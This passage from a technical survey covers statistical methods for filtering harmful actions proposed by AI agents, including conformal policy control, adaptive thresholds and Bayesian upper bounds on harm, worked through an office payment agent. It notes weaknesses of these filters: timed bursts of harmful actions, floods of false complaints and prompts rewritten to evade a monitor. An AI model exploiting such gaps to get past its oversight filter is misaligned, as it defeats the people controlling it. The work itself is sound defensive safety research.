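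Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, credit Fannjiang and colleagues with handling one round of such feedback covariate shift. They extend that work to many rounds, where each new input may depend on everything that came before but the probability of each outcome given the input stays fixed.

Their starting point is that conformal prediction never needed exchangeability as such. It needs the probability that each case in the heap is the new one. For any joint density $f$, let $F_i$ be the total of $f$ over all orderings of the cases that put case $i$ last. The probability is then

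$$p_i = \frac{F_i}{F_1 + F_2 + \dots + F_{n+1}}.$$

The weights all equal $1/(n+1)$ for exchangeable data and reduce to the likelihood-ratio weights under covariate shift. Prinster and colleagues prove that a conformal method with these weights keeps its coverage guarantee for any joint distribution that has a density.

The theorem is less useful in practice than it sounds. With 501 cases, the number of orderings has more than 1,100 digits. The user also has to know $f$, but a company that knew the joint distribution of proposals and harm could calculate the chance that an invoice is fraudulent without any calibration.

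This becomes practical under feedback covariate shift. The unknown chance of each outcome given the input appears in every term of these totals, so it cancels. Only the agent's probability of choosing each input remains, and the developer can compute that if the agent's selection rule is explicit. The sums are still large. Three rounds after an initial log of 500 cases, they require about 127 million terms, so Prinster and colleagues approximate the weights using only the most recent few rounds.

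They tested the approximation on simulated protein design, where a model repeatedly proposes the sequence it predicts will perform best, and on active learning, where a model selects the cases with the most uncertain predictions for labeling. In a design task with 32 training and 32 calibration cases, versions that accounted for the previous three or four rounds kept their target coverage through all ten rounds, while ordinary conformal prediction and the one-round correction did not. In active learning, the three-round version kept its target coverage over 70 steps, while those two methods and adaptive conformal inference fell below it.

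The drawback in the protein tests was that some intervals were infinitely wide. The model's behaviour had changed so much that the new case's own weight took up the entire error allowance. A filter given an infinite interval would block the action. Prinster and colleagues avoided infinite intervals by limiting how sharply the model's choices could shift.

### Capping a new policy

*Conformal Policy Control*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, calibrates that limit. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each context. The company starts with a safe policy $\pi_0$, whose risk it already accepts, and a new policy $\pi$ that performs better but may be dangerous. If it reweighted the log for many versions of the new policy and deployed the most aggressive one that looked safe, it would tend to select a version whose risk had been underestimated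 by chance.

The method creates a range of policies between the two by capping their ratio:

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a \mid x) \propto \min\{\pi(a \mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid x)\}.$$

A very small cap $\beta$ gives the safe policy, and a very large one gives the new policy. For each cap, the developer knows how likely every logged action would have been under the capped policy, and so can compute the weights without a classifier. The method applies the weighted risk rule to the safe policy's data, starting from the smallest cap, and stops before the first cap whose weighted risk exceeds the budget. It must choose the cap before the agent chooses its next action, so it uses the largest weight that any next action could have.

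Suppose the office agent's safe policy proposes payments 10% of the time and its new policy 50% of the time, in the same contexts. The safe policy's log contains four harmful payments among its 500 actions and no harmful emails, and the budget is 2%. With a cap of 1.25, payments receive probability $\min\{0.5,\ 0.125\} = 0.125$ and emails keep 0.5. After rescaling, the agent proposes payments 20% of the time. A payment then has weight 2, the weights in the log add up to 500, and the weighted risk is

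$$\frac{4 \times 2 + 2}{500 + 2} = 1.99\%.$$

This is just within the budget, so the agent may double its payments but not increase them fivefold. At the full 50%, the same calculation gives 4.95%.

The agent can do this by drawing actions from the new policy and rejecting some of them. In this example, it would accept every email and a quarter of the payments, drawing again after each rejection. Because the agent always ends up taking an action, the limit applies to harm per action taken.

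The cap changes which actions the agent takes, and a looser cap need not raise the risk steadily. The theorem therefore relies on stability instead of monotonicity. For losses between 0 and 1, it bounds the expected loss by

$$\alpha + \max\{\alpha,\ 1-\alpha\}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits the average proportional change in the cap when one calibration case replaces another. With a 2% budget, an $\varepsilon$ of 2% nearly doubles the bound. One more harmful payment in the office log would lower the cap from 1.25 to about 1.00, so a company with few harmful cases should not assume that $\varepsilon$ is negligible.

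The theorem also requires exact weights. Calculating these over several rounds takes too much computation, so the experiments treat all past policies as one mixture and estimate the largest possible weight from a sample. Because a sample can miss the true maximum, this step is less conservative than the theorem requires.

One of the three main experiments doesn't involve a changing policy and tests a related rule for losses that can fall as a threshold loosens. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered medical questions, and the method removed claims the model had low confidence in, to limit the average share of false claims among those that remained. Over 25 random splits of the data and 20 limits from 0.5% to 10%, the false share stayed at or below the limit. The method kept at least as many true claims as Learn then Test and the monotone version of conformal risk control.

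In the second experiment, a model chooses which records to learn from in data on robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending. The model starts with 48 records and selects ten more, one at a time. The researchers labelled unusual records, which an uncertain model tends to select, as likely to violate an artificial constraint. Policy control kept violations at the 20% limit while the model's prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without control.

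In the third, a language model with 14 million parameters proposes sequences of 32 symbols in a simulated version of protein design, and some sequences are impossible to make. Over 20 rounds of further training without control, the share of impossible proposals quickly rose above 80%. Policy control kept that share near the chosen limit. Limits above 60% gave slightly better final designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

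These results support using the method to limit exploration. They are much weaker evidence for using it in an office agent with a 2% budget, because the two experiments that change a policy use limits of 20% or more. At small budgets, a few harmful cases in the log are enough to keep the agent close to its old behaviour, as the payment example shows.

The approach also assumes a stationary environment, in which contexts keep arriving with the same frequencies and the same action in the same context remains equally dangerous. If a company retrained its agent in the same month that it took on new suppliers, it would know the ratio between its old and new policies exactly, but it would still have to estimate how the invoices had changed. Computing the ratio also requires the probabilities that both policies assign to each action, which the company may not have if it rents the model from a provider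 that doesn't disclose them.

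## Adaptive conformal inference: moving the threshold after each error

Adaptive conformal inference tightens the filter each time it lets a harmful action through and loosens it slightly after every other step. A company can use this method even if it cannot estimate how its invoices have changed, because the method only requires counting the harmful actions that get through.

Gibbs and Candès designed the method for prediction sets. Each candidate answer has a score for how badly it fits the model's prediction, and the set at step $t$ contains every answer whose score is at most the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of past scores. The level $\alpha_t$ is roughly the error rate the set would have if new cases behaved like old ones. Ordinary conformal prediction holds it at the target $\alpha$, while Gibbs and Candès adjust it after each outcome:

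$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is again 1 for a miss and 0 for a success. A miss lowers the level by $\eta(1-\alpha)$, which makes the next set larger, and a success raises it by $\eta\alpha$. Below level 0 the set contains every possible answer and cannot miss. Above 1 it is empty and has to miss. The level can therefore never stray more than one step outside the range from 0 to 1.

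They tested the method on forecasts of daily stock volatility, with a target error rate of 10%. They examined 12 stocks and show results for four on which a fixed level clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive sets' coverage, averaged over 500 trading days at a time, stayed within the range expected from independent errors at a 10% rate.

### The same update for a filter

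In a filter, the threshold itself can take the place of the level:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \min\{1,\ \lambda_t + \eta(\alpha - L_t)\},$$

where $L_t$ is the loss at step $t$. After a harmful execution, the threshold falls by $\eta(1-\alpha)$. After any other step, including one where the filter blocked the action, it rises by $\eta\alpha$, up to a cap of 1. Scores run from 0 to 1, so the filter allows everything at a threshold of 1 and blocks everything below 0.

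The ratio $\lambda/\eta$ can be read as a balance, measured in harmful executions. With $\eta = 0.05$, the balance is at most 20. At a 1% budget, each step adds 0.01 and each harmful execution subtracts 1. The filter blocks everything while the balance is negative.

The long-run bound comes from adding up the updates. Let $H_T$ be the number of harmful executions in the first $T$ steps. Without the cap, the threshold after $T$ steps would be exactly $\lambda_1 + \eta\alpha T - \eta H_T$. The cap can only lower it, so

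$$\lambda_{T+1} \le \lambda_1 + \eta\alpha T - \eta H_T, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad H_T \le \alpha T + \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_{T+1}}{\eta}.$$

The threshold also has a floor. It falls only after a harmful execution, and the filter executes nothing while the threshold is below 0, so it can never go lower than $-\eta(1-\alpha)$. Since the starting threshold is at most 1,

$$H_T \le \alpha T + \frac{1}{\eta} + 1 - \alpha.$$

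This argument doesn't use probability, so the bound holds even if the company changes suppliers every week, the score is noise, or someone picks each proposal after looking at the current threshold. The bound does require that blocking an action prevents the harm, and that the company learns of each harmful execution before the agent proposes its next action.

With a 1% budget and a step size of 0.05, the bound for 1,000 steps is $10 + 20 + 0.99 = 30.99$, so at most 30 actions can be both executed and harmful. Gibbs and Candès use a slightly looser floor of $-\eta$ in their proof, which would give 31. Both limits are about three times the 10 that a reader would expect from a 1% budget.

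### How 21 harmful actions can pass in a row

The bound allows harmful executions to happen in a row. The threshold starts at 1 and each harmful execution lowers it by 0.0495, so after 20 of them it is 0.01. One more harmful action can still pass if its score is low enough, but that 21st execution lowers the threshold below 0 and closes the filter.

The threshold then climbs by 0.0005 per step, so a closed filter needs about 2,000 harmless steps to open fully. After that, another 21 harmful actions can pass in a row. The whole cycle takes 2,100 steps and contains 21 harmful executions, which is exactly 1%. Blocked steps count as harmless, so the filter reopens on this schedule whether or not the danger has passed. (An attacker can time a burst to exploit this, as a later section describes.)

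The cap prevents a worse failure, in which the threshold keeps rising while the agent behaves well. In the original method, a level above 1 forces an error, which pushes the level back down. Nothing forces an error in a filter, because allowing every action causes no harm while the agent behaves well. Without the cap, 20,000 harmless steps would raise the threshold from 1 to 11, and 223 harmful actions could then pass in a row before the filter closed. The average over the whole history would still be within the bound.

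Because the threshold never exceeds 1, the sum can start at any step, so any 1,000 consecutive steps contain at most 30 harmful executions. Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove the corresponding result for prediction sets in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, where bounded scores limit the threshold both above and below.

For the office agent, harmless emails can loosen the filter for payments. After 2,000 of them the filter is fully open, and the next 21 payments can all be fraudulent. A separate adaptive threshold for payments would stop this, but at 50 payments a quarter, it would take ten years to collect 2,000 harmless payments. The company would need a larger step size, which changes the figures as follows.

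| Step size | Harmless steps to go from 0 to 1 | Harmful executions possible in a row | Limit for any 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 20,000 | 203 | 210 |
| 0.05 | 2,000 | 21 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 3 | 12 |

The largest step size makes the filter erratic, although it looks best in this table. A single harmful execution would drop the threshold from 0.65 to 0.155, and the filter would block much of the agent's ordinary work for the next 99 steps. Gibbs and Candès describe the same tradeoff between adaptability and stability. Their analysis favours larger steps when the distribution shifts faster, but the company rarely knows how fast it is shifting. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) describes a later method by Gibbs and Candès that runs several step sizes in parallel and combines them. This method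 controls errors over shorter periods, but it needs mild smoothness assumptions and loses some accuracy in the long-run error rate.

### What a tight long-run limit costs on stable data

If nothing is changing, an adaptive method makes needless corrections. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, work out how much of this cost is unavoidable. They consider every method that keeps the average error rate close to its target on all possible sequences:

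$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \kappa\, T^{-\beta} \quad\text{for every } T,$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant and a larger $\beta$ means a tighter limit. Adaptive conformal inference with a fixed step size has $\beta = 1$.

They then ask how such a method performs on i.i.d. data, compared with an ideal method that has an error probability of exactly $\alpha$ at every step. The cost is the number of steps at which one method's set contains the right answer and the other's does not. Split conformal prediction, which sets its threshold from past cases much as conformal risk control does, has a cost of order $\sqrt{T}$, because it has to learn the right threshold from data. The main theorem puts the lowest achievable cost under the long-run limit at order

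$$T^{\max\{1/2,\ \beta\}}.$$

For $\beta \le 1/2$, the limit does not increase the order of the penalty. If the limit is tighter than $T^{-1/2}$, no method can match split conformal prediction's accuracy on stable data.

Even a method that always uses the perfect threshold has lucky and unlucky runs. Over a million steps with a 1% error probability, the number of errors has a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 100. A method that must always stay within 21 errors of the mean has to keep moving away from the perfect threshold to cancel out luck.

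Gui and colleagues also give a method that achieves the lowest possible order. It runs split conformal prediction and overrides it only when the next outcome could break the limit. The override outputs a set containing every answer to prevent an error, or an empty set to force one. In 500 simulated runs of 250,000 steps each, overriding caused almost no disagreement at $\beta = 0.3$, and the disagreement grew at about the predicted rate at 0.5 and 0.7. Adaptive conformal inference with shrinking steps accumulated more disagreement under the same limits because it moves its threshold after every observation.

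This result is less discouraging for an action filter, which needs an upper limit on harmful executions but no lower limit. In the version of the theorem with separate upper and lower limits, the looser limit determines the order, so a filter with only an upper limit can keep the $\sqrt{T}$ order however tight that limit is.

This suggests a simple alternative to a moving threshold. The company could keep the threshold fixed and block everything whenever one more harmful execution would take the total more than 20 above 1% of the steps so far. If the true risk is exactly 1%, only about one in 20 runs of 10,000 proposals would ever trigger the stop. The running total would need a cap like the threshold's, or a year with few harmful executions would again allow a very long burst of them later.

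### Decisions that take time to become safe

*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) applies the update to decisions of any kind, such as a robot's route or the speed of a conveyor belt. The loss can be any number between 0 and 1, and a higher $\lambda$ means a bolder decision.

A filter can always block, but a moving robot may have no option that is safe immediately. Lekeufack and colleagues therefore require only that the system is eventually safe. There must be a cautious setting $\lambda^{\text{safe}}$ and a number of steps $K$ such that, if $\lambda$ stays at or below that setting for $K$ steps, the average loss over those steps is within the budget. Their theorem then bounds the average loss after $t$ steps by

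$$\alpha + \frac{(\lambda_1 - \lambda^{\text{safe}})/\eta + K}{t}.$$

A system that takes $K$ steps to become safe can thus add up to $K$ to the total loss.

This can be very pessimistic when the budget is small. Suppose that after the office filter closes, the bank still sends ten payments approved earlier, one per step, and all ten could be fraudulent. The average loss over the following $K$ steps is guaranteed to be at most 1% only if $K$ is at least 1,000, so the theorem allows 1,000 extra harmful payments. Summing the updates directly, as in the proof above, allows only about ten.

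The proof doesn't use monotonicity, so the method can also limit the harmful share of executed actions, which ordinary conformal risk control cannot do. The company uses the loss from earlier, which is $\alpha$ for a blocked action, 0 for a harmless executed one and 1 for a harmful executed one. Adding up the updates shows that the number of harmful executed actions is at most 1% of all executed actions plus 20.99. But a blocked action now leaves the threshold unchanged, because its loss equals $\alpha$. Once the threshold drops below 0, the filter therefore blocks every action until someone resets it.

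Lekeufack and colleagues tested a simulated robot crossing a busy plaza among recorded pedestrians. Their method adjusted how strongly the robot avoided people, aiming for an average distance of at least two metres to the nearest person. At the three larger step sizes, the robot arrived within 18 seconds without a collision, although it came within about 1.1 to 1.3 metres of someone. At the smallest step size, it hit a pedestrian. A planner that used adaptive prediction sets for the pedestrians' movements took about 25 to 27 seconds and had collisions at every step size. Its sets sometimes grew so large that the robot stopped, and people walked into it. Stopping was unsafe in that plaza, and a company should check that blocking is safe for its own agent, since a blocked insurance payment, for example, could leave the company without cover.

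### Tests on learned safety filters

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) tests a design much closer to an action filter. A neural network estimates the safety of each action a vehicle's controller proposes, and a cautious backup controller takes over if the estimate is too low. Earlier filters of this kind used a fixed cutoff, but this one adds a safety margin based on how much the network has overestimated safety in the past. Adaptive conformal inference widens the margin after an overestimate larger than the current margin, and narrows it otherwise.

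A simulated car drove for 1,000 steps in each of 25 runs, getting a new goal each time it reached one. The table shows averages per run.

| Filter | Unsafe steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Fixed cutoff | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, 40% target error rate | 44.0 | 1.32 |
| Adaptive, 10% target error rate | 19.9 | 0.80 |

The strongest evidence for the method comes from the 40% setting, where the adaptive filter had fewer unsafe steps than the fixed cutoff and reached slightly more goals. The adaptive filter also had fewer unsafe steps in a simpler driving test with randomly disturbed speed and steering. With disturbed steering, for example, it had 1.7 unsafe steps in runs of about 600 steps, compared with 4.8 for the fixed filter.

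However, a step counts as unsafe here when the network's own safety value is too low, and the guarantee concerns that same value. If the value is wrongly high for a dangerous position, the mistake doesn't count as an error in either the theorem or the table. An office filter that relied on a language model to judge which executed actions were harmful would have the same problem.

The guarantee also bounds violations as a share of all steps, including those run by the backup controller. At the 10% setting, the backup controller ran 46% of the steps, so up to about 19% of the original controller's steps could violate the limit.

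### Larger corrections for costlier mistakes

The basic update treats a fraudulent payment of 20 euros like one of 50,000. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, make the correction larger when the mistake is more expensive. In a filter, a harmful execution would have the loss

$$L_t = 1 + s\,c_t,$$

where $c_t$ is the cost as a fraction of the highest possible cost and $s$ is a severity factor chosen by the user. The long-run average of this loss is at most $\alpha$. Each harmful execution contributes at least 1, so the harm rate is also at most $\alpha$. It contributes at least $s\,c_t$ as well, so the average cost is at most $\alpha/s$.

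If the highest possible payment is 50,000 euros, the budget is 1% and $s$ is 10, the long-run average loss is at most 50 euros per proposal. The effect on bursts is larger. With a step size of 0.05, two fraudulent payments of 50,000 euros close a fully open filter, whereas the basic update could let through 21, together worth more than a million euros.

Wu and colleagues use the method to control simulated physical systems whose behaviour changes over time. A model predicts how close each action will bring the system to a forbidden region, and the controller must keep a margin that depends on past prediction errors. The theorem assumes that some action, such as emergency braking, always keeps that margin.

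The tasks were designed so that the controller could perform better by breaking the limit. The results below cover 10,000 steps of MountainCar, a standard simulation of a car in a valley. A lower task objective is better.

| Method and target | Steps in violation | Average cost | Task objective (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 10% | 5.98% | 0.00376 | −2.06 |
| Cost-aware, 10% | 1.53% | 0.00079 | −1.91 |
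| Standard, 1% | 0.89% | 0.00023 | −1.94 |

Wu and colleagues compare the methods at equal targets, where the cost-aware version has far fewer violations. But the standard method with a 1% target beats the cost-aware one with a 10% target in every column, so on this benchmark the improvement could come from greater overall caution rather than from responding to severity. The bound on cost is still useful to a company that measures its losses in money.

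### Blocked actions never show their outcome

When the filter blocks a payment, the company usually never finds out whether it was fraudulent. The basic update for $\lambda$ still works, because a blocked action has loss 0 either way. The original method doesn't work here because it recalculates quantiles from the scores of the right answers, which must be known at every step.

The missing outcomes matter when the company wants to compare thresholds. The company knows an executed action's loss at every threshold, but it knows a blocked action's loss only at thresholds below the action's score. If it recalibrated on executed actions alone, its new log would contain no harmful actions with scores above the old threshold, so every higher threshold would look exactly as safe as the old one.

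Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study an even harder case, where the outcomes of the system's own decisions never become known. At each step, their method either gives a prediction set or requests the right answer, but never both. It requests the answer with probability $\epsilon$ and weights each answer by $1/\epsilon$, which gives an unbiased estimate of how well every threshold would have done so far. It then favours the thresholds with the best estimates. A company using this method would send randomly chosen proposals to a reviewer, including some that the filter would have allowed.

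The method needs surprisingly few answers. Over $T$ steps it asks in a share $T^{-1/3}$ of them, or 4.6% for 10,000 steps. The expected share of steps with a correct set is at least

$$b - \frac{2\sqrt{\ln m} + 1}{T^{1/3}},$$

where $b$ is a target chosen by the user, $m$ is the number of candidate thresholds, and a step spent asking counts as a failure.

This guarantee is far too loose for a 1% budget. With 32 thresholds and 10,000 steps, the guaranteed share is 22 percentage points below the target. Even with $b$ at its maximum of 1, where nothing in the method favors small sets, a guarantee of 99% requires more than 100 million steps.

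Skalse and colleagues tested the method on a safety monitor that sorts prompts for language models into 14 categories, one safe and 13 harmful. When users' prompts were rewritten to evade detection, the underlying classifier's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 59.1%. Their method, given answers for only about 5% of prompts, needed somewhat larger sets to be right as often as adaptive conformal inference, which was given every answer. On the rewritten prompts, with a target of 75%, their method was right 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the number of thresholds. This is encouraging for monitoring but far from reliable enough for a payment filter. The theorem also assumes that the sequence of cases is fixed in advance, which excludes attackers who respond to what the filter does.

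Yang and colleagues allow such attackers and assume that the right answer becomes known only when the prediction set contains it. They treat each candidate threshold as a slot machine with unknown payouts and adapt an algorithm for choosing among them. Larger sets contain all the smaller ones, so a miss at one threshold implies a miss at every threshold that gives a smaller set. In tests on images and aircraft-wing noise, their method approached or stayed below the target error rate, sometimes by using large sets.

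Yang and colleagues' theorem supports these results less than it appears to. Its bound on the excess error rate includes a remainder term, and part of that remainder is, by definition, the excess error rate itself. The bound therefore limits nothing unless the remainder shrinks, which they check in experiments but do not prove.

### Harm that surfaces late

A supplier may take six weeks to complain that a payment never arrived. At 500 proposals a quarter, the office agent makes about 250 more proposals in that time, and the filter lets all of them through even if every one is harmful.

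One way to handle a fixed delay of $\tau$ steps is to base each update on the level used $\tau$ steps earlier. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show that this splits the method into $\tau$ interleaved sequences. With a delay of five, steps 1, 6, 11 and so on form one sequence, and steps 2, 7, 12 and so on form another. Each sequence is ordinary adaptive conformal inference with its own bound. This is a drawback for a filter because each sequence has its own allowance of 20.99 harmful executions, so a delay of 250 steps raises the total allowance to about 5,250.

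A single threshold that moves whenever an outcome arrives does much better. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) extends its guarantees to outcomes that arrive up to $D$ steps late by multiplying the size of a single update by $D$ in the bounds. The same reasoning gives a filter the limit

$$H_T \le \alpha T + \frac{1}{\eta} + D(1-\alpha),$$

because up to $D$ harmful actions may already have gone through when the threshold reaches 0. For the office agent, this permits 277 harmful executions in 1,000 steps, compared with 30 when outcomes are immediate. The method discards anything that arrives more than $D$ steps late, so fraud discovered after that would never move the threshold.

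A company could keep the original limit by treating every executed action as harmful until it is proven harmless. The threshold would fall by 0.0495 at each execution and rise by 0.05 when the action turned out to be harmless. The total number of harmful executions from the first step onwards would again be at most 1% of proposals plus 20.99, however long the outcomes took. But the filter would execute no more than 23 of the first 250 proposals, so this is practical only for a few slow and dangerous kinds of action.

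How much a delay matters also depends on how long old information stays relevant. El Halabi and Brandt compare the delay with how long the pattern in past errors takes to fade. A six-week delay does little damage if the same fraud scheme runs for a year, but the correction comes too late if each scheme lasts a week. In their simulations, the ratio of the two times predicted performance well when errors decayed steadily towards normal, but it was less informative about overall performance when volatility came in clusters or the system switched between regimes.

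### Wrong reports of harm

The bound applies only to reported harm. If employees notice only half of all fraudulent payments, the filter can satisfy a 1% limit on reported fraud while the true long-run rate is 2%. If a fixed number of reports are wrong, each harmful execution recorded as harmless adds one to the limit on the true number of harmful executions.

False alarms do no direct harm, but they stop work. Each one leaves the threshold 0.05 lower than it would otherwise be, and recovering that takes 100 harmless steps. Someone able to file 21 false complaints in quick succession could close a fully open filter. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) concerns error signals that an adversary may have corrupted. The filter receives no signal about fraud that nobody reports, so the company can learn of it only from another source, such as a random audit of executed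 payments.

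## Bayesian upper bounds on the probability of harm

A Bayesian filter can block a fraudulent payment before any similar payment has gone wrong, as long as one of its theories predicts the fraud. Suppose the office log contains a dozen payments to suppliers who had changed their account numbers, all harmless. But the company's bookkeeper had phoned the supplier before each payment, and invoices that failed this check never reached the log. One theory is that changed account numbers are nearly always routine. Another is that criminals send many of the changes and the phone calls kept the fraud out. Both theories fit the log, but they predict different outcomes when an agent pays such an invoice without a call.

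In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (February 2024), Bengio argued that even unlimited observations can be compatible with several causal hypotheses. A model trained only to fit the data tends to settle on one of them and may be confidently wrong. Bengio proposed that an AI system should track all plausible hypotheses and reject an action if any of them predicts major harm.

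Averaging over the theories is less cautious. A theory with 3% of the posterior weight can add at most three percentage points to the average, even if harm is certain under that theory. If the harm cutoff is 5%, that theory alone cannot stop the payment.

Averaging over the theories would give the correct probability of harm given the data if the true theory had been drawn at random from the prior. A minority of the theories would then include the true one exactly as often as their combined weight implies. But a company's prior is usually a guess, so Bengio and colleagues treat the true theory as fixed and look for a bound that holds whichever theory it is, provided it has some prior weight.

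### Independent cases and the eventual bound

The simplest result concerns i.i.d. observations. Let $q_t(i)$ be the posterior weight of theory $i$ after $t$ observations, and let $h_i(x)$ be the probability of harm that theory $i$ assigns to $x$, a proposed action together with its context. An asterisk marks the true theory. Bengio and colleagues assume that there are finitely or countably many distinct theories and that the true one has positive prior weight. Then, with probability 1, the posterior weight of the true theory tends to 1 and all the other weights tend to 0.

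This follows from a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949, which gives the same conclusion for every possible true theory outside a set with total prior weight zero. Any theory with positive prior weight, such as 1%, cannot belong to that set, so the conclusion holds for it. The argument doesn't carry over to uncountable families, where a single theory can have zero weight.

The filter then finds the theory $\hat\imath$ with the largest product $q_t(i)\,h_i(x)$, which favours theories that are both plausible and alarming. It uses that theory's estimate of harm. Once the true theory has the highest weight,

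$$q_t(*)\,h_{\hat\imath}(x) \;\ge\; q_t(\hat\imath)\,h_{\hat\imath}(x) \;\ge\; q_t(*)\,h_*(x).$$

The first inequality holds because no theory outweighs the true one, and the second because $\hat\imath$ has the largest product. Dividing by $q_t(*)$ gives $h_*(x) \le h_{\hat\imath}(x)$, so from that time on, the estimate is at least the true probability of harm for every action in every context.

The theorem doesn't give the number of observations this takes. The number depends on the theories and on luck, and the company can't tell when it has made enough. Take the two theories from the introduction, under which 2% or 20% of payments to new payees are harmful, with prior weights of 90% and 10%. Suppose the grim theory (20%) is true. The first payment is harmless with probability 80%. If it is, the product for the mild theory is larger (0.0183 against 0.0166), and the filter puts the risk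 of the next payment at 2% when it is really 20%.

The logarithm of the true theory's weight divided by a rival's grows on average, with each observation $z$, by the relative entropy

$$\sum_z p_*(z)\log\frac{p_*(z)}{p_i(z)},$$

where $p_i(z)$ is the probability that theory $i$ gives to $z$. For the grim theory against the mild one, this is about 0.30 per payment, so at the average rate it takes around seven payments to overcome the nine-to-one prior. If the two theories differed only on a kind of payment that makes up one proposal in a thousand, it would take more than 7,000 proposals. Rare and dangerous actions are therefore the ones for which the eventual bound is likely to arrive too late.

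### Why the true theory keeps some of its weight

An office agent's observations are not independent, because its own choices affect what it sees next. For example, paying one fake invoice may attract ten more. Bengio and colleagues therefore let each theory assign probabilities to whole histories, with each observation depending on everything before it. The true theory may then never dominate, because a rival can make the same predictions from some point on and keep its weight indefinitely.

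The true theory does, however, rarely lose most of the weight it started with. To see why, write $q_t$ for its weight after $t$ observations. Let $p_*(z)$ be the probability it gives to the next observation $z$, given the history so far, and let $\bar p(z)$ be the average of all the theories' probabilities, weighted by the current posterior. Bayes' rule gives

$$q_{t+1} = q_t\,\frac{p_*(z)}{\bar p(z)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{q_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{q_t}\cdot\frac{\bar p(z)}{p_*(z)}.$$

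The observation comes from the true theory, so the expected value of the inverse weight is

$$\sum_{z:\,p_*(z)>0} p_*(z)\cdot\frac{1}{q_t}\cdot\frac{\bar p(z)}{p_*(z)} \;=\; \frac{1}{q_t}\sum_{z:\,p_*(z)>0}\bar p(z) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q_t}.$$

The true probabilities cancel, leaving a sum of the averaged probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. The sum is below 1 only if some rival theory assigns positive probability to observations that the true theory rules out. A quantity like this, whose expected next value is never above its current value, is called a supermartingale.

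The grim theory illustrates the cancellation. Its weight starts at 10%, so its inverse weight is 10. If the next payment is harmful, the weight rises to 52.6% and the inverse weight falls to 1.9. If the payment is harmless, the weight falls to 8.3% and the inverse weight rises to 12.025. If the grim theory is true, these outcomes have probabilities of 20% and 80%, so the average inverse weight is $0.2 \times 1.9 + 0.8 \times 12.025 = 10$, the same as its starting value.

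Ville's inequality, which also supports the anytime-valid certificates for conformal filters, applies to the inverse weight as it does to a gambler's wealth. The chance that the inverse weight ever reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value is therefore at most $\delta$. In terms of the weight itself,

$$P\big(q_t > \delta\,q_0 \ \text{ for every } t\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

If the true theory has a prior weight of 1% and $\delta = 5\%$, its posterior weight has at least a 95% chance of always staying above 0.05%.

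This result is close to the best possible in general. Bengio and colleagues construct an example with two theories that differ only in the probability they assign to the first observation, which is $\delta$ under the true theory and 1 under the other. If $\delta$ is 5% and the true theory starts with a weight of 1%, there is a 5% chance that its weight drops to 0.0505% after the first observation. The weight then stays there because both theories make the same predictions about all later observations.

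### The plausible set

A filter can use this result by consulting every theory that has kept enough weight. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from the highest posterior weight to the lowest. The theory in position $n$ belongs to the plausible set if

$$q_t(i_n) \;\ge\; \kappa \sum_{m=1}^{n} q_t(i_m),$$

where $i_m$ is the theory in position $m$ and $\kappa$ is the mass ratio. In other words, the theory must hold at least a fraction $\kappa$ of the total weight of itself and everything ranked above it. The filter can work down the list and stop at the first theory that fails, because all those below it fail too.

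A simpler rule that admitted every theory with weight at least $\kappa$ could admit none if the weight were spread thinly over very many theories. The relative rule always admits the top theory, and its set is finite for any $\kappa$ above 0. If the top theory has 90% of the weight and $\kappa$ is 0.0005, the set contains at most 211 theories.

Now choose $\kappa$ below $\delta q_0$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the weight of the true theory always stays above $\delta q_0$, and so above $\kappa$. The sum on the right of the rule is never more than 1, so the true theory always belongs to the plausible set. Writing $S_t$ for that set, we get

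$$P\Big(h_*(x) \le \max_{i \in S_t} h_i(x) \ \text{ for every } t \text{ and every } x\Big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The bound holds at all times and in all contexts at once because it depends on a single event, that the true theory stays in the set. As long as that happens, the highest estimate of the probability of harm from any theory in the set is at least the true probability, whatever action the agent proposes. Checking more actions therefore does not increase the probability that the bound fails. Learn then Test, by contrast, has to divide its failure probability among the thresholds it tests.

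If the filter blocks every action whose highest estimated chance of harm is above $C$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ it never allows an action whose true chance of harm exceeds $C$. The average loss at any step is therefore at most $C + \delta$, which allows comparison with conformal methods. A company that tolerates a 1% risk could set $C$ and $\delta$ to 0.5% each. But the failures covered by $\delta$ may all occur together, because if the true theory drops out of the set, the filter can keep allowing the same kind of dangerous action for a long time.

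The guarantee requires a guess at $q_0$, the prior weight of a theory that nobody has identified. If the company guesses too high, it may set $\kappa$ too high and lose the guarantee. (The next section covers true theories with no prior weight, and posteriors that the filter can only estimate.)

### One payment under four theories

The office agent proposes to pay an invoice with a changed account number, and nobody has phoned the supplier. The company has four theories about such payments.

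| Theory about changed account numbers | Posterior weight | Chance that this payment is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| They are almost always routine | 0.90 | 0.1% |
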